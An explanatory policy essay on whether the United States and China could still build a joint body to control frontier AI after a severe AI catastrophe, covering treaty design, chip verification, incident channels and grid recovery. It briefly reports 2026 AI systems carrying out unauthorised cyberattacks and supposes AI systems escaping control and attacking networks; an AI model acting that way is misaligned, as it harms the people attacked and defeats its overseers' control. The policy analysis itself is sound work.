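# Governments' remaining capacity to act after a severe AI catastrophe

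## Why a catastrophe might bring joint control, and why it might also prevent it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Training and running these systems takes large quantities of specialised chips and the data centres that hold them, together called compute. No international organisation controls the systems, the companies or the compute. Any government supervision is national, with each government responsible for the companies on its own territory.

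Governments that pool control of frontier AI development hand their separate control to a joint international organisation, which would have to enforce the agreement. Enforcement would depend on verifying that the parties comply, for example by counting chips or inspecting data centres. People disagree about whether pooling is desirable, and some expect rival governments to accept it only after an AI catastrophe. If they are right, pooling may be difficult to carry out, because the catastrophe may damage the governments that would have to set up the organisation.

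Governments have kept control separate so far because the country in the lead has the most to give up. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and will not allow it (A News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Superintelligence strictly means AI beyond human level, but Trump uses the word for advanced AI in general. Nine days earlier, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", even as they set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

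Rivals also face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that AI company leaders increasingly think progress may need to slow, but that none can risk slowing down alone. States face a harder version of this problem because neither side can easily see what the other is running in its data centres.

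### The argument in premises

The worry about acting after a catastrophe rests on these premises:

1. Rival governments will pool control of frontier AI only after a catastrophe whose severity exceeds some level.
2. A catastrophe that severe reduces what governments can do.
3. Agreeing, setting up and enforcing a joint body takes a minimum capacity.

So the range of severities at which governments are both willing and able to pool control may be narrow, or even empty.

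Let *s* be the severity of a catastrophe, *s_w* the severity at which governments become willing to create a joint body, *C(s)* the capacity they have left afterward, and *C_min* the minimum capacity they need to build one. The workable range is every *s* for which *s* ≥ *s_w* and *C(s)* ≥ *C_min*. If capacity falls steadily as severity rises, it reaches *C_min* at some severity *s_c*, and the range runs from *s_w* to *s_c*. If *s_w* is larger than *s_c*, the range is empty, because any catastrophe severe enough to make governments want a joint body also leaves them unable to build it.

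The conclusion includes "may" because the premises don't determine either number. The "only" in premise 1 means that severe harm is necessary for pooling, but it may not be enough. A joint body needs at least the United States and China, so both have to be inside the range at the same time. The more reluctant government sets the lower end of that range, and the more fragile one sets the upper end.

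A milder catastrophe might frighten governments without crippling them, but it would also leave working much of the electricity, networks and computers that both officials and AI systems need. If the event was a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, the systems responsible could still be running while diplomats negotiate, perhaps over networks that those systems can reach. This problem applies to the kind of event that most worries many advocates of joint control, though not to every catastrophe. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a pathogen, for example, the chatbot would not be resisting human control.

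### Severity, capacity and willingness

Representing severity by a single number, *s*, is a simplification. Severity has three measures (deaths, economic loss and loss of government functions), and a catastrophe can be severe by one and mild by another. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet parliaments kept legislating and ministers kept negotiating by video. A cyberattack that erased a state's tax, payroll and identity records might kill almost nobody but leave that state less able to keep an agreement than the pandemic left most countries.

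The two ends of the workable range probably depend on different measures. Deaths and visible disruption do most to frighten people into accepting joint control they would otherwise refuse, while the loss of government functions does most to reduce governments' capacity to act. A catastrophe that kills many people but disables few institutions could therefore leave a wide range, and one that kills few people but disables many institutions could leave none. The comparison therefore has to include the type of catastrophe as well as its size. A catastrophe profile describes the type by setting out what the event damages, what it spares, whom it hits and whether it is still going on.

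Remaining capacity is what governments can still do after the catastrophe, whether or not they are willing to do it. In late 2026 the United States has its capacity intact, but its president refuses to make an agreement. Another government might desperately want an agreement but be unable to get instructions to its negotiators. Outsiders may see only that a government is absent from the talks in either case, but persuasion would help only in the first and repairs only in the second.

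Governments' willingness to share control may not rise steadily with harm, either. Much depends on which system, company or state they conclude caused the event. A government that blames a rival may become less willing to share control as its losses mount. In that case *s_w* is not really a threshold, and premise 1 is too simple.

### How much harm political will requires

Yvette Cooper came close to stating premise 1 in July 2026, when she was British Foreign Secretary. In *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), an essay for the think tank Chatham House, she wrote that nuclear agreement came only after the world had seen Hiroshima. She added, "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," which Bicer quoted in *UK's top diplomat warns of 'AI Hiroshima' and shifting world order* (2026). Her example supports the premise, but it is only one case. Her advice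 makes sense only if the premise describes a tendency that governments can overcome.

Even a government that wants to act early may not want to pool control with other states. Britain's Foreign Secretary, addressing the UN Security Council on 23 September, asked for rigorous testing, visibility into what companies are doing, and a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of these requires a state to hand over control.

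The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, are a test of premise 1 at the low end of the scale, since they killed nobody. If the premise is right, they should have caused concern but not led governments to pool control. That is roughly what happened, though the concern went further than a sceptic might have guessed.

In late July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that it had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* endorsed the request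 but pointed out that it is limited, since the signatories want mechanisms ready for later coordination and did not call for a slowdown now. How far the incidents prompted the letter is also doubtful, because Axios attributed the new momentum to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability.

A company that pauses its own training can restart it at will, so such pauses are weak evidence of what governments would accept. Government restrictions are better evidence. Earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar (Fortune, 2026). The US government can therefore hold back frontier systems, and it did so because of their capabilities, before any catastrophe, but it was acting alone and on its own companies.

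On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its main measures are internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Voters' views shifted more than the White House's did. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring. That figure may overstate concern about losing control of AI, because voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures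 to restrict data centres, and people can oppose data centres simply because of their electricity bills.

Proposals in Congress multiplied. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen, and a reworked bill with wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. One bipartisan Senate bill began largely because an Anthropic researcher resigned, an event that harmed nobody, according to Semafor's sources, cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). This suggests that the will to act does not simply depend on the amount of harm.

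By early December none of this had become a federal law on frontier AI, and AP found no clear consensus on what one should contain. Part of the explanation is the number of votes needed to override a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he considers hard to reach at today's level of concern. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so even if they all vote to override, they will need at least 11 Republican senators and around 30 House Republicans. An override would also produce only a domestic statute, because Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty.

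The level of harm in premise 1 therefore depends partly on who holds office. Another president might have gone further after the same incidents, and this one might hold out through something much worse. Events since the summer also don't show whether the public needs to see more harm before it demands action or the political system needs more time to respond.

The two rivals have made some progress with each other. Besides the alert channel, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each country keeps full control of its own systems under both arrangements. Meanwhile, a spy scandal around Nvidia's chief executive has set off one of the strongest pushes in Congress, which is for tighter limits on selling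 chips to China. Wiblin thinks such limits would strengthen the US negotiating position if Washington ever wanted a treaty. They could equally intensify the rivalry that stands in the way of one.

### Whether a clear warning would come at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that more harm would lead to joint control. They argue that a clear and survivable warning may never arrive, in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion site to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They say danger does not grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, people get used to the bad behaviour of weak systems because it looks contrived or minor, and once a rogue superintelligence exists, humanity has essentially already lost.

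Any disaster that people survive would then come from a much weaker system, and developers could treat it as a reason to continue. After an AI-assisted bioweapon attack, for instance, they might say that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID-19, which did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses even though the pandemic may have started with a laboratory leak.

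Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism dates from August 2025, when they could describe the response to existing warning signs as a collective shrug. Since then, most voters in an election exit poll have named AI and data centres as a major factor, which is a stronger response. COVID-19, one of their precedents, is also an imperfect guide because experts still dispute its origin, and the response to an event with an undisputed cause might have been different. Their other precedent supports a more hopeful conclusion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, provided that people in government had prepared for it. They want such a ban and do not recommend an international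 coalition to develop AI. If they are right, *s_w* could be quite low in a world that had done this preparation, but out of reach without it.

People in AI governance use the term "warning shot" for a disaster short of extinction that might prompt effective action. Several conditions must hold for one to succeed. It must happen early enough for a response to matter. It must harm people severely and suddenly, because gradual harm is easy to get used to, and it must surprise those whose minds need changing. They must believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did. Their anger must then turn against further AI development, although the obvious reaction to an AI-assisted cyberattack is to buy AI-assisted defences. Someone must also have a workable policy ready.

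A more severe catastrophe causes a greater shock, but it does little to meet most of the other conditions for joint control and can make some of them harder to meet. After an engineered pandemic, investigators would have to show that the culprits had relied on AI, and the company might not have kept the chat records needed to prove it. Governments would be occupied with hospitals and food supplies, possibly for years, while companies continued training new systems in data centres undamaged by the virus.

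## What a joint body would need, and what can be prepared beforehand

How much capacity governments need after a catastrophe depends on what the joint body has to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out one design in detail, a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI development short of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. It appeared in the 2026 proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, and a longer 2025 version contains a treaty text with commentary.

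The coalition would limit how far anyone may develop frontier AI, but would not build any of its own. Neither government could raise the limits alone, so the coalition counts as a form of pooling. Scher and colleagues want governments to adopt the agreement before any catastrophe, so their design shows how much work it would take under normal conditions. Damage from a catastrophe would make most of that work harder.

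### The tasks in order

The most dangerous AI development has to stop first, because it could continue while governments discuss everything else. To stop it, officials need a list of the data centres where companies train frontier systems, a way to reach the people who run them, and the legal power to give the order. They also need engineers on site who can tell a training run from ordinary use, because the same chips do both and a hospital or bank may rely on the ordinary use.

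Scher and colleagues define the limit by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

These limits assume that no one has yet trained a system that can do catastrophic harm simply by running. Scher and colleagues want to stop before that point. They write that once such a system exists, governments must control the running of AI as well as the training, which takes more invasive measures. After an AI catastrophe, such a system would probably already exist, and other people may hold copies. A joint body founded then would need more capacity than the one in the draft.

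To agree on terms, each government needs negotiators who take instructions from someone with the authority to commit the state. The negotiators need secure lines to their own government and to the other side, and technical staff who can explain what a clause would allow. In the treaty text, the coalition's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues keep the number small so that the coalition can adapt quickly. But because decisions require consensus, a government that is unable to respond blocks them, as it would by refusing.

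The draft partly addresses delay by letting the Director-General, who heads the coalition's technical body, change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so the emergency limits expire if either capital is out of contact for longer than that.

Arms control has usually taken much longer. The START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful, citing the responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the Cuban Missile Crisis as signs that threats on that scale can produce fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Both cases show that fear can make governments more willing to cooperate, but those governments had kept nearly all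 their capacity. The missile crisis destroyed no ministries, and the US government was working again within days of the 2001 attacks.

Limits on training are hard to enforce unless someone knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would find them by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. At each site, inspectors could check the chips' unique identifiers and compare the building's power draw with what the declared chips should use. Both methods are listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). This work depends heavily on sales and customs records, because without them inspectors can't tell how many chips are missing.

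Some of those records are outside the two main countries, because Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

The draft lets owners keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,600 would need about a week. If the count starts a few months late, small clusters hardly matter, but someone with a large cluster could finish several banned training runs.

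Securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model, is more urgent still, because nobody can reliably recall a file once a thief has copied it. Companies need security staff, working access controls and logs of who has opened the files. Governments need the power to inspect those arrangements and to search for stolen copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that auditors may find it easy to confirm that a data centre is safe against chip theft, but harder to confirm that it meets the much higher standard of security that weights require.

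Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing. They need technical skill, a right of entry, the companies' own declarations to check against, and a way to report findings without leaking secrets. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, describe six ways to verify large-scale AI use:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do
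- taps on the network between chips, which intercept data so that inspectors can compare it with the declared use
- sensors such as power meters, combined with checks that declared work is reproducible
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think that each of six verification methods, three technical and three that depend on people, could eventually verify compliance largely on its own. For now, governments could use the three that depend on people with relatively little preparation, but a determined cheat could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. A joint body founded in a hurry would therefore rely mainly on people. But whistleblowing and interviews work only if insiders talk, and Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. A catastrophe that scattered the workforce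 or made people afraid to speak would weaken the methods closest to ready.

Governments have reached arms control agreements without full inspection before. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Each side can use these methods with its own staff. They work less well for AI because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show which model is training inside. Scher and colleagues think inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

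### How long inspection bodies take to set up

A joint body also needs staff and money. The technical body in the draft has seven divisions, from chip tracking to legal compliance, and the members of the Executive Council pay for its regular budget. At the start, the money would come from two treasuries, so damage to either would threaten the whole budget. Skilled staff may also be scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict, and the joint body would need some of those people to inspect the others.

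Earlier inspection bodies took from weeks to years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the IAEA was founded in July 1957. It now employs about 2,500 people. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began work. That body employs about 500 people.

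The UN inspections in Iraq started much faster. On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and the first inspectors arrived about six weeks later. A new 21-member Special Commission oversaw most of the work, using experts borrowed from governments, while the IAEA handled the nuclear side. The teams could be small. One had 44 members when Iraqi forces trapped it in a Baghdad car park for four days in September 1991 to stop it leaving with documents. The inspectors used satellite phones to tell the world what was happening.

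Inspections can begin within weeks, as they did in Iraq, but the conditions there were unusual. The IAEA already had inspectors, other governments had experts and aircraft to spare, and the country under inspection had just lost a war. After a global AI catastrophe, governments might need their experts at home. The countries under inspection would include the two strongest in the world, and no one could impose terms on them as the Security Council did on Iraq.

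Delay also weakens limits on training compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability to a third each year. If that rate continued for four years, roughly the time the chemical weapons treaty took, developers would need only 1/81 as much compute for the same result. The joint body would then have to find much smaller clusters than its founders had in mind. A catastrophe might slow research, but governments couldn't count on that.

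The last task is enforcement. The coalition in the draft would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions against a violator, and its members could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Sanctions require working banks and customs services. Anything stronger requires intelligence good enough to identify the right target, armed forces that still take orders, and leaders who can consult each other before acting. Scher and colleagues expect that a US-Chinese agreement with no enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before another country's developers caught up. The two governments could therefore postpone some enforcement against third countries, but they would need to be able to check on each other from the start.

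### What the minimum consists of

The minimum capacity (*C_min* in the previous section) is a list of functions, some more urgent than others. Within days, two governments need to be able to halt training, protect model weights and talk to each other. They might have weeks or months to count chips and recruit inspectors, as long as the halt holds. A country that has no diplomats to spare in the first month may have some by the sixth.

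The minimum also depends on how ambitious the joint body is. The two governments could start by ordering their own companies to stop, exchanging lists of data centres and watching each other by satellite. Scher and colleagues describe a similar staged approach, which begins with transparency and confidence-building. The early stages demand much less capacity than the full body, but they give each side less assurance. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. That suspicion would probably be worse after a catastrophe whose cause was in dispute.

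### How many functions a government needs at once

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to count the functions a government needs in an AI crisis. The August 2026 pilot lists 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. It covers emergency response, so it is most relevant to the halt and only partly relevant to the founding of a joint body.

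The team drew up about 28 scenarios in four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. For each pairing of capability and scenario, team members themselves judged whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each.

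The paper calls a capability indispensable in a scenario if the response required it, nothing could replace it, and it would be at least partly effective. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the paper concludes that a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail. The biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities.

The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could deploy without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where governments could draw more on existing institutions.

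Mengesha and colleagues describe these results as tentative. Scenarios within a class varied as much as the classes did from one another, so knowing that a scenario is classed as "loss of control" helps a planner less than one would expect from the averages. Rating the other 52 capabilities could lengthen the lists of indispensable ones but not shorten them.

The pilot also does not measure damage, because the raters judged what a generically competent government could improvise. A government that had lost its officials or its electricity could presumably improvise less. When judging each capability, the raters assumed that the capabilities leading up to it were missing and that the later ones were in place. This helped them be consistent, but the ratings therefore cannot show how one failure would cause the next.

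A joint body that needs many functions can be fragile even if each function is likely to survive a catastrophe. Suppose it needs 12 functions, none of which can be replaced, and each has a 0.9 probability of surviving. If they survive or fail independently, the probability that all 12 survive is 0.9^12, or about 0.28. For an even chance of keeping all 12, each would need a survival probability of about 0.944. The 0.9 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figures, and changing the other assumptions would change the result a great deal.

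| Assumption | Probability that the joint body has what it needs |
|---|---|
| All 12 functions needed, independent failures | 0.28 |
| Any 11 of the 12 are enough | 0.66 |
| Two governments each need all 12 | 0.08 |
| One shared cause has an 8% chance of destroying all 12, and each still survives with probability 0.9 overall | 0.71 |
| Every function has an independent backup that is equally reliable | 0.89 |
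| Every function has a backup, but half the time it fails along with the original | 0.54 |

If each function's chance of survival is fixed at 0.9, a shared cause of failure makes it more likely that all 12 survive, because the failures bunch together and leave more cases in which nothing fails. The probability that all 12 survive would be 0.9 if they always survived or failed together, and could fall as low as zero if the failures tended to happen in different cases.

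In practice, a shared weakness often adds to the danger each function already faces. A further 20% risk of a blackout that disables every function would reduce the first figure in the table from 0.28 to 0.23. When functions fail together, governments also have fewer working ones left to repair the rest.

Backups help most when they don't share the original's weaknesses. A second communications system on the same power grid adds little protection against a blackout, while a copy of the chip records kept in another country could survive the loss of a whole ministry.

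### Preparation as a reply

The best reply to the worry about lost capacity is that governments have to create most substitutes before they need them. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues accept that rapid international progress may be possible only after a crisis. They argue that the shock could speed up decisions and weaken vetoes, but that the quality of what follows depends heavily on work done beforehand.

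They draw on three main cases. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, which locked computers in many countries, led to stronger national cyber authorities and clearer norms for how states should behave online. COVID-19 is their cautionary case, because the global response was disjointed. They conclude that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

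The financial case supports this well. The Financial Stability Board grew out of an earlier forum, and the committee behind Basel III had existed since the 1970s. Wilkinson and colleagues also briefly mention Chernobyl, another good example. Five months after the accident, governments used an existing agency, the IAEA, to adopt two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance.

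None of these events left governments unable to respond. The financial crisis ruined banks and put people out of work, but finance ministers could still meet. WannaCry disrupted hospitals without disabling the states that ran them. Even the pandemic, by far the deadliest of the three main cases, left power grids and networks running. The cases are good evidence that preparation helps a working government, but little evidence of how much it would help one that had lost many of its officials or records.

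Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaty texts in advance, in modules that negotiators can combine, with agreed red lines for unacceptable AI risks. They would give national AI safety institutes formal mandates to act in a crisis, with funding and preset trigger conditions. They also call for tools to shut models down, better information-sharing with companies, and diplomatic back-channels like those of the Cold War. Mengesha and colleagues add the easy step of naming the institution that will lead in each kind of AI crisis.

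The table sets these proposals, and some further preparations that the tasks suggest, beside what would still have to work after the catastrophe.

| Task | What governments can prepare | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | Shutdown procedures, a lead agency with a crisis mandate | The agency, the data centre operators and a link between them |
| Agree terms | Treaty modules, red lines, a back-channel | Leaders who can commit their states |
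| Count chips | A chip register with copies in several countries | Inspectors who can travel and get into buildings |
| Secure weights | Better security at companies, fewer copies | Access controls and people to run them |
| Inspect | Tested sensors, trained inspectors | Host governments that admit the inspectors |
| Staff and fund | A list of experts, money in reserve | Experts whom governments can spare |
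| Enforce | Agreed penalties and rules for using them | Banks, customs, intelligence services and armed forces |

Preparation probably saves the most time on the terms, since negotiators can begin with a text that lawyers and engineers have already checked. Officials who have practised the halt can also carry it out in hours rather than days. Preparation helps much less with enforcement, because a list of penalties cannot replace a customs service or an army. It helps more with counting and inspecting, because sensors installed beforehand would reduce the number of inspectors a joint body needs. However, Baker and colleagues' technical methods still need research, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat them.

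Drafting an agreement in advance doesn't settle the underlying disagreements. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through an international agreement. A crisis might change both positions, or make each government more protective of its secrets.

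Governments may also prepare for the wrong event. According to Mengesha and colleagues, pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. A treaty text that deals only with huge training runs would likewise be of limited use after an attack with a small model that anyone can download. Drafting the treaty in modules reduces this risk, because negotiators can leave out the ones that don't fit.

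### The incident channel between the United States and China

The White House announced in September that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

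In November, Bessent said the dialogue now existed. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November the channel was still under development, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

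Much of the remaining work is domestic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster Voice of America (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the US and Chinese governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff, he said. A government can't warn its rival about an incident that its own companies haven't disclosed. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026 and New York's will take effect in January 2027, but Congress has passed no federal equivalent.

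In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to deal mainly with incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system forcing a hospital to close by attacking its computers when no one intended it to. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. In either case, an early message could help establish who was responsible. If an AI system escaped from a US company and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, and Beijing might believe this more readily if the warning arrived before the damage. The two governments could later use the same channel to propose a joint halt.

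The channel would not give either side the right to inspect anything or order a shutdown. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The channel needs working equipment and people to answer at both ends, which a severe catastrophe could take away.

Either government could also stop answering for political reasons. China and the United States agreed in 1998 to hold military talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. The talks stopped in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A government that blamed its rival for an AI catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to break off contact.

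## Electricity, communications and computing after severe damage

Sending a warning about an AI incident requires electricity at both ends and a network in between, as does almost everything else a joint body would do. Networks need electricity, data centres need electricity and networks, and banks and ministries need all three. The grid also depends on communications, because engineers need telephones to restart it. In systems this closely connected, failures can spread faster than anyone can diagnose them. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI agents to make such accidents more common as companies add the agents to already complex infrastructure.

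### How long each system runs without the grid

When grid power fails, some cell sites can give normal service for weeks or months if trucks keep refuelling their generators, while others offer limited service for several hours to a day, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *FCC Assisted in Hurricane Maria Network Restoration* (2021). Remote towers typically have batteries for only a few hours. Home internet usually stops at once because the router has no power, and people then switch to their phones and overload the cell sites that still work.

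| System | How long it runs without the grid | What it needs after that |
|---|---|---|
| Home and office internet | Stops at once, unless the building has its own power | A generator, and a provider that is still running |
| Mobile sites | A few hours to a day at many sites, weeks or months at the best equipped | Fuel deliveries |
| Large data centres | Commonly one to three days on stored diesel | Fuel deliveries and working network links |
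| Card payments and cash machines | Until the shop, the machine or the bank loses power or its connection | Cash, or a restored network |
| Satellite phones and shortwave radio | Hours to days on a battery | A small generator or solar panel |

A data centre's batteries only cover the short gap before its diesel generators start. After that, the servers can run as long as fuel keeps arriving, but a ministry can't use them if its own building has lost its connection. Some AI companies have installed gas turbines beside their data centres, so they could continue training AI systems while nearby government offices had no power, provided the gas kept flowing.

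Electronic payments depend on electricity, communications and computing. After Hurricane Maria, people in Puerto Rico could not use cards or cash machines to buy food and water. A government in that position also needs another way to pay the drivers who bring diesel to its generators.

Governments can lengthen these times by regulation. In December 2025 Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation proposed that telecoms operators keep their most important sites running for 24 hours without mains power, intermediate sites for 12 hours and the rest for four (*The Government submits to public hearing the royal decree on security*, 2025). Operators would have to maintain mobile coverage for 85% of the population for at least four hours. The government planned to approve the decree by the end of 2026 and to require coverage for half the population in the first year, according to Engadget's *Spain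 will require carriers to keep mobile networks live during power outages*. This would rise to 65% in the second year, according to CircleID's *Spain to Require Four Hours of Mobile Service During Power Blackouts*.

### Why a dead grid restarts slowly

Most power stations cannot start without electricity, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. To restart a dead grid, engineers use the few stations that can start on their own, mostly hydroelectric ones, or draw power from a neighbouring grid. They build small islands of working network and add generators and customers to each island in steps. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so connecting a city too early can black out the whole island again. Once the islands are stable, engineers join them.

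Spain and Portugal had to do this on 28 April 2025, when both lost their entire mainland supply at 12:33 Spanish time. The load was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. An expert panel found that power swings, gaps in voltage control and a cascade of disconnecting generators combined to cause the collapse, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

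Spain's grid was receiving power from France eleven minutes after the collapse, and from Morocco twenty minutes later. The first thermal power station reconnected at 15:14, and the first two islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, merged at 17:49. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) gives two different times, 22:30 and 23:32, by which about half of demand was restored. That report and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), both state that 99.95% of demand was restored by 07:00 the next morning.

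Some of the preparations failed. Several power stations with a legal duty to start on their own could not do so stably and had to wait for power from elsewhere. Distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely, so they sent crews by road. Control centres had trouble reaching those crews because the telephone network was failing too.

In Portugal, more than one in three mobile users had no service at the worst point that evening. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an analysis for the network-testing company Ookla, found large differences between operators. Outages peaked at just over 16% of subscribers for MEO, which had large battery reserves, and at almost 70% for Vodafone. More than 90% of subscribers to DIGI, a newer operator, lost service within four hours, and its network remained badly disrupted for over a day, probably because central equipment had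 failed as well as the masts. A four-hour battery in Spain would have run out at 16:33, more than an hour before engineers joined the first two electrical islands.

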